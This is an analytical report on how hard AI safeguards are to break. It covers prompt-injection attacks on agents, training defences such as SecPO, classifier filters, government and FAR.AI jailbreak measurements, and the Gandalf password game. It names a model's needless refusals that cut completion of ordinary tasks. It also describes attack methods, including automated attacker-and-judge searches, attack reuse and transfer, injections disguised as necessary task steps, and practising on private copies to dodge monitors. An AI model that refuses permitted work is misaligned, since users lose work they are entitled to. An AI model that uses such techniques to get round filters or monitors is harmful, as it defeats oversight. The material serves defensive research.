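SecPO's 8.8% is seven of 80 scenarios (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%), and GPT-5.5's 11.3% is nine. The two are therefore indistinguishable on this test, although GPT-5.5 is a much larger model and its provider may run further defences around it. Both median costs are rough, since one more success could shift them noticeably. The gap between either model and Gemini 3.1 Pro is real. Gemini completed 95.9% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, more than any other model in the table, but was among the cheapest to attack.

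### The cost of the failures

The table omits failed searches, which also add to the attacker's effort. With SecPO, 73 of the 80 searches failed. If each of those used its full 800 attempts, the attacker made about 60,000 attempts in total for seven successes, or roughly 8,600 per success. An attacker could lower that number by abandoning each scenario early and moving to the next. Stopping at the median number of attempts shown above would keep half of the successes and avoid most of the wasted attempts.

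| Target | Attempts per success, failed searches run to 800 | Attempts per success, giving up at the median |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 210 | at most 32 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 320 | at most 130 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 8,600 | at most 1,900 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6,500 | at most 460 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 160 | at most 64 |

By either count, SecPO multiplies the attacker's work by at least 40 over the undefended model, but the median number of attempts in successful attacks rises only sevenfold. The medians also come from different sets of scenarios. The seven in which attacks succeeded despite SecPO were probably among the easiest, while the 65 in which they succeeded without it included many harder ones.

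The successful attacks on the SecPO model cost about 15 cents per attempt. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker who never gives up early spends about $1,300 per success, compared with about $7 for the undefended model. These figures will become outdated. Chen and colleagues also released a version of the attack that uses cheaper models to write and judge the candidates. It can run all 80 scenarios for less than $200 even if every search fails, or less than $2.50 per scenario of 800 attempts. The success rates in the table come from the expensive version, and the cheaper one may find fewer working attacks, but the choice of attacking model can evidently change the price as much as the defence does.

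The test makes attacks look easier than they would be in practice because it assumes the attacker knows the user's request, the surrounding harmless data and the format of the model's input. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the attacker. Someone without that knowledge would need text that works for many requests, like the attacks CAISI's testers wrote.

Other assumptions make attacks look more expensive. Each of the 80 searches starts afresh, but an attacker can reuse what worked elsewhere, so the first few victims cost the most to attack. Kurakin and colleagues measured the benefit of reuse with groups of cooperating attack agents that drew on a database of attack strategies. They tested 100 scenarios, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target and Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker. When the database started empty and stayed empty, the target withstood all 150 attempts in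 35 of them. When the agents added each new success to the database, the target did so in only 5.

Attacks also carry over between models. In the contest that CAISI helped to analyse, attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was seldom true. An attacker who succeeds against a strong model may therefore be able to compromise several weaker ones with almost no extra effort.

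Chen and colleagues propose making attacks harder to produce by having leading models refuse to write them. They found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models do refuse, while several open-weight Chinese models still help. Results from Kurakin and colleagues give this idea some support for the strongest targets. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in at least about 97% of scenarios when open-weight models attacked it, and in 87% when it attacked itself. Refusals would do little to protect a weaker target such as Gemini 3.6 Flash, which withstood the open-weight attackers in at most 15% of scenarios.

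### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Meta-SecAlign and SecPO both rely on the wrapper around the model to put untrusted text into a separate type of message, and both train the model never to take instructions from messages of that type. This requires the wrapper to identify which text is untrusted. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner helped develop both methods, so the criticism of the older one comes partly from its own developers.

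In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) build each training example from a clean input, which is an ordinary request with some data attached, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. They then insert an unrelated instruction into the data, perhaps a question about the history of yoga, to make the injected input. The undefended model's answer to the clean input, here the recipe, is the proper answer, and its answer to the inserted instruction alone is the hijacked one. Training should make the model give the proper answer to the injected input.

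The method for doing so is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a model from pairs of better and worse answers. DPO compares the model under training with a fixed reference model, here the undefended model. It measures how far training has raised the probability of the better answer relative to the reference, and subtracts the corresponding figure for the worse answer. Write π for the model under training, π₀ for the undefended model, G for the proper answer and H for the hijacked one. π(G | injected) is then the probability that the model gives the proper answer to the injected input. The difference, called the margin, is

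m = β log [π(G | injected) / π₀(G | injected)] − β log [π(H | injected) / π₀(H | injected)]

and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The constant β, which is 0.1 in both papers, sets how strongly the reference constrains the model. A larger margin gives a smaller loss.

Chen and colleagues identify the reference model, an earlier version of the model being trained, as the weak point. The loss discourages the new model from moving far from this version, which is a sensible way to stop training from damaging its other abilities. But on injected inputs the earlier version follows attackers' instructions, so the loss also discourages the new model from learning to ignore them.

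Their remedy starts from an imaginary ideal model with two properties. Given an injected input, it responds exactly as if the injection were absent. Given a clean input, it responds exactly as the undefended model does. Together these imply that the ideal model's behaviour on an injected input is the undefended model's behaviour on the clean one:

π_ideal(answer | injected) = π₀(answer | clean).

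Nobody has the ideal model, but the trainer made each injected input out of a clean one and still has both. The right-hand side is therefore available for every training example. SecPO puts it in place of the old reference:

m = β log [π(G | injected) / π₀(G | clean)] − β log [π(H | injected) / π₀(H | clean)].

The loss is still −log σ(m). The only difference is that the undefended model now receives the clean input when it serves as the reference.

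Suppose, using invented numbers, that the undefended model is 1,000 times as likely to give the hijacked answer as the proper one on the injected input, and 1,000 times as likely to give the proper one on the clean input. Suppose also that training has made the new model equally likely to give either answer to the injected input. The new model is a great improvement on the old reference, with a margin of 0.1 × log 1,000, or about +0.69, and a loss of 0.41. It is still far short of the ideal, against which the margin is −0.69 and the loss is 1.10.

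Training then corrects the model in the same direction under both losses, but with these numbers the correction is twice as large under SecPO. The increase is greatest for examples in which the injection most changed the undefended model's preference, so training focuses on the inputs that were most dangerous. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered the log probability of the hijacked answers to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

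The experiments are a better reason to believe in the method than the mathematical argument. Chen and colleagues prove that minimising their loss is equivalent to rewarding secure answers while staying close to the ideal model, but the proof assumes unlimited data and a particular statistical model of preferences. They note that their training pairs may not fit that preference model.

### Stronger attacks in training, and what they cost

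SecPO also changes the injections used in training. Meta-SecAlign uses simple ones from templates, so its training includes no refined attacks. Chen and colleagues instead attack the model while they train it. This method, called adversarial training, had earlier given image classifiers some real protection. For each example, an attacking model proposes eight injections, the model under training responds to them, and a judge model scores how far each response follows the injection. The attacking model uses the scores and the judge's comments to write eight more. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the best injection becomes the training input.

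To see how much each change contributed, they tested simpler tasks without tools, again with 800 attempts each.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Qwen3.6-27B: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Older loss, stronger attacks | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| SecPO loss, stronger attacks | 12.3% | 13.3% |

On the larger model, the new loss accounted for most of the improvement. The training attacks were found with a different search method from the one used to test the model, so its resistance was not limited to the method it was trained against. A third kind of attack, which uses reinforcement learning to train a dedicated attacking model, succeeded against the finished Qwen model 1.8% of the time with ten attempts.

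Only the small Llama model went through the full procedure, which took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors and involved about 4.6 million test attacks across 19,157 training examples. Chen and colleagues saved the resulting injections and trained the Qwen model on them, which took seven hours on eight H200s and required generating no new attacks. The Qwen model resisted new attacks well, even though its training set was fixed and had been optimised against a different model. This result qualifies the 2025 study's conclusion that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise, and suggests that the strength of the attacks in the set matters a great deal.

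The saved injections are public, so other developers can avoid most of the burden. SecOPD is a separate training method for models that reason before answering. When Chen and colleagues replaced its original injections with the saved ones, the search attack's success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4%. Neither Meta-SecAlign nor SecPO adds computation to a user's request after training.

A defence can also make a model less useful. SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, always put its training injections at the end of the data. Models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own, and often returned nothing. Llama 3.3 70B completed 6.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks after this training, down from 59.8%. Chen and colleagues largely fixed the problem in Meta-SecAlign by putting about half of the injections at the beginning of the data and taking the training answers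 from the model itself.

SecPO shows no such loss. The Qwen model completed 90.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with it and 89.7% without it. On AgentDyn, where the agent must change its plans according to what it reads, both versions completed 71.7%. In one of those tasks, the user asks the agent to replace a pair of shoes if their rating is below 4.0. The SecPO model found that the rating was 3.2 and bought a better pair within the budget. However, these tests are small. AgentDyn has 60 ordinary tasks, and the confidence interval for 71.7% runs from 58.6% to 82.5%, so a loss of several points could easily go unnoticed.

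Using facts from untrusted text is also easier than deciding which instructions in it to follow. Chen and colleagues say that reliably following such an instruction only when it agrees with the user's request remains an open problem. Caution may already be making Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 less useful. Strong fixed attacks succeeded against it only 2.2% of the time, compared with 7.6% for SecPO and 20.8% for GPT-5.5, but it completed only 70.0% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the gap in task completion to needless refusals.

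### How many attacks a runtime measure must catch

The more attacks the model resists by itself, the fewer its filters and monitors have to stop. Suppose an operator will accept a 1% chance of a hijacking over 100 attempts. If the model alone is hijacked once in 100 attempts, a filter must stop 99% of the attacks that would have worked. If the model is hijacked once in 1,000, the filter needs to stop only 90%. The operator can then set the filter less strictly, so it blocks fewer harmless messages. Since nearly all messages are harmless, this may be the largest benefit of better training.

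The calculation assumes that the filter catches attacks that fool the model as often as it catches others, which is doubtful. Chen and colleagues found that the attacks that still worked on the SecPO model often present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. One used a claim in a project's documentation that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran an extra piece of code. Such text resembles ordinary work, and the same resemblance made many attacks hard for the filters in the 2025 study to detect. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on the SecPO model in one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might have noticed nothing wrong.

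The two kinds of defence complement each other better against unreadable attacks. The SecPO models' parameters are public, so white-box attacks are possible. On the small Llama model, one such attack succeeded 5.8% of the time and another 10.6%. Chen and colleagues exclude these attacks from their main tests because the attacks produce text that no person would write, and a simple filter for improbable text can catch it.

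A monitor that counts suspicious messages is more useful when attacks take more attempts. Successful attacks on the undefended Qwen model took a median of 13 attempts, so an alarm after 20 suspicious messages would come too late for more than half of them. With SecPO the median was 96, so the same alarm would come in time for at least half. But the alarm helps only if the attempts pass through the monitored system, and an attacker can practise on a private copy of the SecPO model instead.

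An operator also cannot assume that the number of attempts needed on AgentDojo holds elsewhere. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 web-browsing tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of tasks, and adapted ones on 65.23%. On AgentDojo, attacks on the same model had succeeded in only 11.3% of scenarios after 800 attempts.

Part of the difference comes from the attacker's goal. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 28.52% of the browsing tasks when the goal was to change something, such as a setting or a record, and on 81.43% when the goal was only to influence the model's answer. A runtime measure that checks the agent's actions could stop only the attacks that try to change something.

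## Filters around chat models, measured in expert hours

When the harm is in a model's answer, a runtime measure has no tool call to block and can only inspect text. Chat services therefore use one classifier to check what the user sends and another to check the model's answer. If either classifier's score passes a threshold, the service refuses the request or cuts the answer short. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Anthropic. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across a wide range of prohibited requests.

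Universal jailbreaks are the focus because the assumed attacker has no scientific training, needs help with many steps of making a weapon, and cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. If a technique gets a detailed answer for 60% of the steps, and each step is independent of the others, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, taking the 60% from their most successful red-teamer. The model shows why partial success is less useful than it seems, but it does not estimate the risk, because a real attacker could look up the missing steps elsewhere.

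### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into permitted and forbidden categories. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden ones include acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model with no refusal training writes requests in each category and answers to them, and another model removes any refusals. The developers then produce more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by adding known jailbreak techniques. They also have a model invent further attacks.

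The classifiers are language models fine-tuned on these examples and on a pool of harmless text. A classifier trained without the permitted categories would refuse far too many legitimate questions about chemistry. To cover a new danger, the developers edit the rules and generate new training data, which is much quicker than collecting and labelling real conversations.

Users of a chat service see the answer while the model is still producing it. A filter that waited for the end would either delay every answer or catch harmful text that was already on the screen. The output classifier therefore produces a score after each token, which estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. Let y be 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let p(t) be the score after t tokens. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

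λ · L + the sum over t = 1, …, T of BCE(y, p(t)).

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. L is the usual next-token prediction loss, which stabilises training, and λ sets its weight.

A service cannot take back a decision to stop an answer, so in use the decision depends on the highest score reached so far. Training on that maximum from the start is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the classifier. Sharma and colleagues therefore begin training with the score at each token and gradually shift to the running maximum.

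### A robust prototype and a usable one

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They told participants how the system was built and, for most of the programme, let them revise a submission after learning which answers had passed. An answer passed if it had at least half as much relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards, as graded by a language model.

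None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions at that standard, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the standard was the full detail of an unguarded model, the best participant obtained answers to six questions across all of their reports combined. One report first appeared to be a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software error that released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions, since more than 30 reports got past the filters on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

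On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore provided nearly all of the protection on these prompts. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too high a rate for a commercial product.

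Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation and covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, more permitted categories and new thresholds. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It blocked over 95% of a large set of machine-assembled attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. Some of those attacks were designed to get past classifiers, but nobody revised them after they failed against this version. This version was practical to use, but it had not been tested with anything comparable to the thousands of hours people spent attacking the earlier system, which was too strict to use.

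*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2025 design against human attackers, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. Participants found four jailbreaks that drew out answers to all eight new test questions at half detail or better, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each. The original design was therefore vulnerable to universal jailbreaks at a practical refusal rate. Active participants in the 2025 contest had averaged roughly 26 hours each, so their combined total of thousands of hours is little evidence of what one person could achieve in a hundred.

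### A cheap check before a costly one

The older output classifier received the answer without the question, but some answers are recognisably harmful only when read with the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, replaced both the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that scores the answer in the context of the whole conversation. This made successful attacks rarer but raised computation by 50%, because a larger model now had to run on every answer.

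They recovered that computation, and much more, with a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes doubtful ones to a larger classifier, which makes the final decision. Because the first check only refers cases onward, it can raise many false alarms without blocking anybody. The first classifier is about a third of the size of the second, and it passes on about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

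1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. Any large further saving had to come from the first check.

The first check in the final version is a linear probe, which reuses calculations the chat model already performs. As the model produces each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score z, which the function σ from the SecPO loss turns into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

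A probe this simple needs careful training because the label describes the whole exchange. The harmless opening of a harmful answer is therefore labelled "harmful", and a standard loss would train the probe to flag harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's loss in proportion to e^z, where z is now the average score over the last 16 tokens. A harmless opening has a low score, so it adds little to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer has a high score and adds a lot. Averaging keeps a single odd token from stopping an answer.

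The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The combination works better than either alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. Because the probe uses almost no compute, average compute falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction.

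The table compares how often people broke each version and what each cost to run. A high-risk find is a technique that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions at half detail or better. A universal jailbreak here is one that got it to answer all eight.

| System | Added computation (older filters = 100) | Red-team attempts | High-risk finds | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
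|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The fall in computation is the firmest result. The newest system adds less than 1% to the chat model's computation, assuming the older filters still added about 24%, as they did in 2025. The gain in robustness is less certain. If the newest system were as easy to break per attempt as the oldest, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing at most one success in 198,000 attempts. The three newer designs combined had 8 high-risk finds in 993,000 attempts, and a difference that large from the older filters would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. But the systems guarded different chat models, and Anthropic changed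 the questions and the bounties partway through.

In Cunningham and colleagues' like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the older filters to 0.05% with the newest system. The larger drop they emphasise, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares figures from different measurements. Because attacks are rare, most of the requests that the newest system refuses are probably still harmless.

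These refusals fall mainly on people with a legitimate interest in the subject. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise for chemistry questions, and the newer probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. For Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately widened what it calls the safety margin in cybersecurity, a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. It later narrowed the biology filter, which, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, now blocks many fewer benign requests than at launch and sends those it blocks to a less capable model. A biologist blocked by mistake therefore still gets an answer, though probably a worse one.

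### Ten minutes and seven hours

Anthropic ran all of those contests on its own systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, attacks the safeguards of several companies and records how long its experts need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the first model and over 7 hours on the second, a roughly 40-fold rise. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute credits added protections, including better safety training, filters such as Anthropic's, and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

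It had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave prohibited information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The 40-fold figure compares two different kinds of work. The team used an already public vulnerability against the first model, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its discoverer spent finding it. For the second model, the team had to invent a new attack. Part of the increase therefore reflects the developer's success in blocking known techniques, which is valuable because most people who misuse a model presumably rely on techniques that others have found. But the figure, which rests on a single pair of models, does not show that inventing a jailbreak became 40 times as hard.

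Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Davies also reported that jailbreak times for different companies' latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. A filter trained on rules about one subject protects only that subject, so a company can truthfully report strong safeguards even when someone has just posted an easy jailbreak on another topic.

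General capability explains little of the differences. The institute plotted models' scores on GPQA, a test of advanced scientific knowledge, against their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. A linear fit explained about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies noted a slight upward trend but attributed most of the progress to companies' investment in protection. The competition measured how often a fixed collection of attacks succeeded, not the time needed to find a new one, and the two could relate to capability differently. The result still agrees with CAISI's finding that more capable agents were not consistently harder to hijack.

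The system card for GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released in 2026, includes a newer figure from the institute. Developing a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks took the institute six hours of expert time. The jailbreak worked on every prohibited query OpenAI supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI's filter for this subject was also a cascade, in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity and a second model reasoned about each answer and blocked the dangerous ones.

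OpenAI changed its safeguards several times in response, but the institute could not verify the final ones because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked every confirmed high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testers. Six hours is close to the earlier figure for biology, which suggests that at least one company had extended serious protection beyond biology. The models and subjects differ, so the comparison does not show whether the best-defended systems became harder or easier to break between 2025 and 2026.

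Other evidence on the models of 2026 comes mostly from their developers, and the two results below do not measure attacker effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 sums up internal and external tests by calling the model's cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. OpenAI reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

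### Whose hours

Davies calls the time his team needs a "pretty rough metric". It depends first on who is attacking. The institute's team had about two years of experience in this work and its own tools, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. The bounty contests also suggest that other attackers would need longer. In an estimated 1,736 hours, participants found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's newest system. If participants like these find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, that result implies a rate below one per 580 hours, at 95% confidence.

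The institute's 7 hours are for a different system, so the ratio of the two numbers does not measure the value of expertise. Anthropic's two-classifier cascade allows a more direct comparison. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 attempts, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort. A long contest among willing amateurs can therefore miss weaknesses that a few specialists will find.

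The time to a successful jailbreak, like the median costs of attacks on agents, excludes failed attempts. The only high-risk jailbreak found on the newest system took 30 hours, but contest participants spent 1,736 hours in total, and a rate based on one success is very uncertain.

Automation makes hours even harder to interpret, because a program can keep working after its operator has left. The participants in that last contest averaged 114 attempts an hour, so some of them probably used scripts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's team sending a model thousands of automated prompts after it had refused, until it complied. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the government testers built a system that repeatedly refined a weaker jailbreak until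 it became an effective universal one. In February 2026 the UK institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

If a program does most of the searching, an attack could take less human time but more queries. The defence might then look weaker when measured in expert hours, even though breaking it takes as much computation as before and is more likely to get the attacker's account blocked.

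FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, measures effort in dollars instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a test of four leading models with a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. The testers sent several hundred thousand prompts and calculated what an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every subject tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro took less than $300.

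The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. That is at least 240 times the price for Grok 4.5, a wider gap than the one Davies described between companies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own tests. If those tests measured the model without its filters, much of its resistance to jailbreaks must have come from the filters.

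Dollars make automated attacks comparable, but these prices assume an attacker who runs the toolkit without learning from the results. For some models, an expert's adjustments produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also deliberately left out some attacks and describes the results as a floor on what attackers can achieve. A price above $14,000 therefore applies to this toolkit, and a skilled attacker with better methods might pay much less. FAR.AI had earlier helped test Anthropic's filters, though it reports running the same attacks on all four models.

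### After the first success

Both hours and dollars measure the effort of finding a jailbreak once. If an attack takes 7 hours to develop and its inventor shares it with 100 people, the effort comes to about 4 minutes per user. In the institute's 10-minute result, for example, an expert needed only to find and apply something already public. According to FAR.AI, some components that worked in its test came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes.

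The severity scale that Anthropic proposed in 2026 for cyber jailbreaks has four scores, one of which is for discoverability. A technique that is already public gets the full discoverability score, and one that needs months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. The other three scores cover the skill needed to turn the technique into a working attack, the number of tasks it works on, and how far the result goes beyond what existing tools provide. The number of hours needed to find a first jailbreak mainly affects the discoverability score, and only until somebody publishes the technique.

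The last of these scores matters because a model can comply without being much help. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA while applying two attacks of a type that had got past the older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker using this type of attack may therefore get a wrong answer, and a novice would not know. But the gap between the two results suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability. The institute likewise warns that the compliance it measures may not indicate risk, because the measure does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

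People also disagree about whether a particular jailbreak has succeeded. Kovacs reports one such dispute, over Fable 5, in SecurityWeek. Anthropic examined a researcher's examples and concluded that the model had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

A shared jailbreak technique is useful only until the developer stops it from working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose staff would benefit from having a way to report jailbreaks. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods so that techniques it had already stopped would not start working again.

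The developer can make this kind of repair only if it controls the running system. The institute notes that anyone who holds a model's parameters can switch off the filters around it and easily remove its training to refuse, and that the developer cannot patch a copy it no longer hosts. Once a jailbreak for a model released that way becomes public, others can use it without repeating the hours of work that went into finding it.

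## The Gandalf game: blocking users after repeated suspicious messages

A company that runs its own model can repair it after a jailbreak. It can also count how often its filters flag each user's messages, and block users who are flagged repeatedly.

Much of the public data on this idea comes from Gandalf, a free web game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password it has been given. The security company Lakera released the game in May 2023. Players could send as many messages as they liked. Lakera reported that about 8% of players passed all seven original levels. By January 2025, more than a million people had submitted over 40 million messages and password guesses.

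Lakera also sells filters that protect language models while they run. Check Point (2025), a larger security company, announced that it would buy Lakera and advertised the attacks collected through Gandalf as one of the product's strengths. Lakera's staff wrote the study described here and had a commercial interest in finding that added defences work. But they released their data and code, so others can check the results.

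### Six levels and three applications

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) turned the game into a randomised experiment. In October and early November 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 attack messages to a modified version. Each player faced one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) in one of three applications: a general chatbot, a tool that summarised the player's text, or a chatbot meant to discuss only wizards. All three models are now several generations old.

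Level A had no defence, and level B added a short instruction to protect the password. Players who passed both faced three stronger defences, C1 to C3, in random order. C1 kept the short instruction and added a keyword check on the player's message and the model's answer. C2 also kept the short instruction, and called the same model a second time to judge whether the exchange gave the password away. C3 replaced the short instruction with a long one that described many tricks. Level D combined the keyword check, the second model call and the long instruction.

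A player had to enter the correct password to advance, so the game recorded successes without a language model to grade the answers. The tests of Anthropic's filters had needed such a grader.

### Weighing attackers against ordinary users

Pfister and colleagues judge a defence by whole sessions, where a session is everything one player sends at one level of the game. If an attacker gets the password on the 51st message, the defence has stopped 98% of the messages but still failed.

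They score a defence as

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR.

Q measures security as the share of attackers' sessions in which no attack succeeds. R measures usefulness as the share of ordinary users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much usefulness counts relative to security. V is the resulting score, and higher is better. Blocking every message gives Q = 1 and R = 0, so the score is 1 − λ.

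Because Q and R are both rates, λ has to reflect how rare attacks are as well as how much harm they do. Suppose one session in 1,000 is an attack, and the developer thinks one successful attack is as bad as hindering 1,000 ordinary sessions. The two terms should then have equal weight, so λ is about 0.5. If attacks were ten times rarer and just as harmful, λ would be about 0.91, and the developer should accept a much weaker defence to avoid hindering users.

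The table gives results for the general chatbot running on GPT-4. Pfister and colleagues measured the burden on legitimate users with 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public collection and 60 borderline prompts they wrote to trigger the defences. One of the borderline prompts was a request for advice on protecting a password.

| Level | Sessions in which the attacker failed | Average messages per successful session | Ordinary prompts wrongly blocked | Borderline prompts wrongly blocked |
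|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no defence | 11% | 1.4 | – | – |
| B: short instruction | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| C1: keyword check | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| C2: second model | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| C3: long instruction | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| D: all combined | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

Only players who had beaten every other level reached level D, which may explain why it appears weaker than C3 in the first column. These players still needed far more messages to succeed. The results for C3 may be slightly too favourable because a software error put a second, incorrect password in the chatbot's long instruction for the first three weeks, though Pfister and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. They also warn against ranking the types of defence, because they put more work into the long instruction than into the second model.

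The false positive rate depends at least as much on the choice of test users as on the choice of defence. With all the defences switched on, the chatbot wrongly blocked about one in 50 ordinary prompts and about one in four borderline prompts. A company's technical support desk, where people often ask about passwords, might see a rate closer to the second. Most of these false positives came from the keyword check, the simplest defence, which needs almost no computation.

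Counting blocked prompts also misses some of the burden. The long instruction wrongly blocked only 0.2% of ordinary prompts on GPT-4, but it made the median answer about 15% shorter than the undefended model's and shifted its content. On the newer GPT-4o, the median answer was about 11% shorter. Nobody rated the quality of these answers, and the shorter ones may be just as good. Still, an instruction about one password changed the model's answers to unrelated questions, and users would not have seen a refusal that they could complain about.

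### Narrowing the task and combining detectors

The simplest of the three measures that Pfister and colleagues recommend is to give the model a narrower job. In the general chatbot, 62.4% of players got past level B, compared with 38.4% in the wizard chatbot and 25.6% in the summariser. Nearly the same proportion of players passed the undefended level in all three, so the groups were probably similar in skill.

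The narrower applications lost their advantage at the final level. Of the players who had beaten all the C levels, 2.9% beat level D in the general chatbot, compared with 6.3% for the summariser and 6.4% for the wizard chatbot. Fewer people got that far in the narrower applications, and those who did were presumably better at the game. The keyword checks and worked examples also differed between the applications, so narrowing the task may not explain the whole difference at the earlier levels.

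The study also did not measure how much usefulness a chatbot loses when it is limited to fewer subjects, because the harmless prompts went only to the general chatbot. A customer support tool may lose almost nothing, but a general assistant would lose most of its uses if most subjects were banned.

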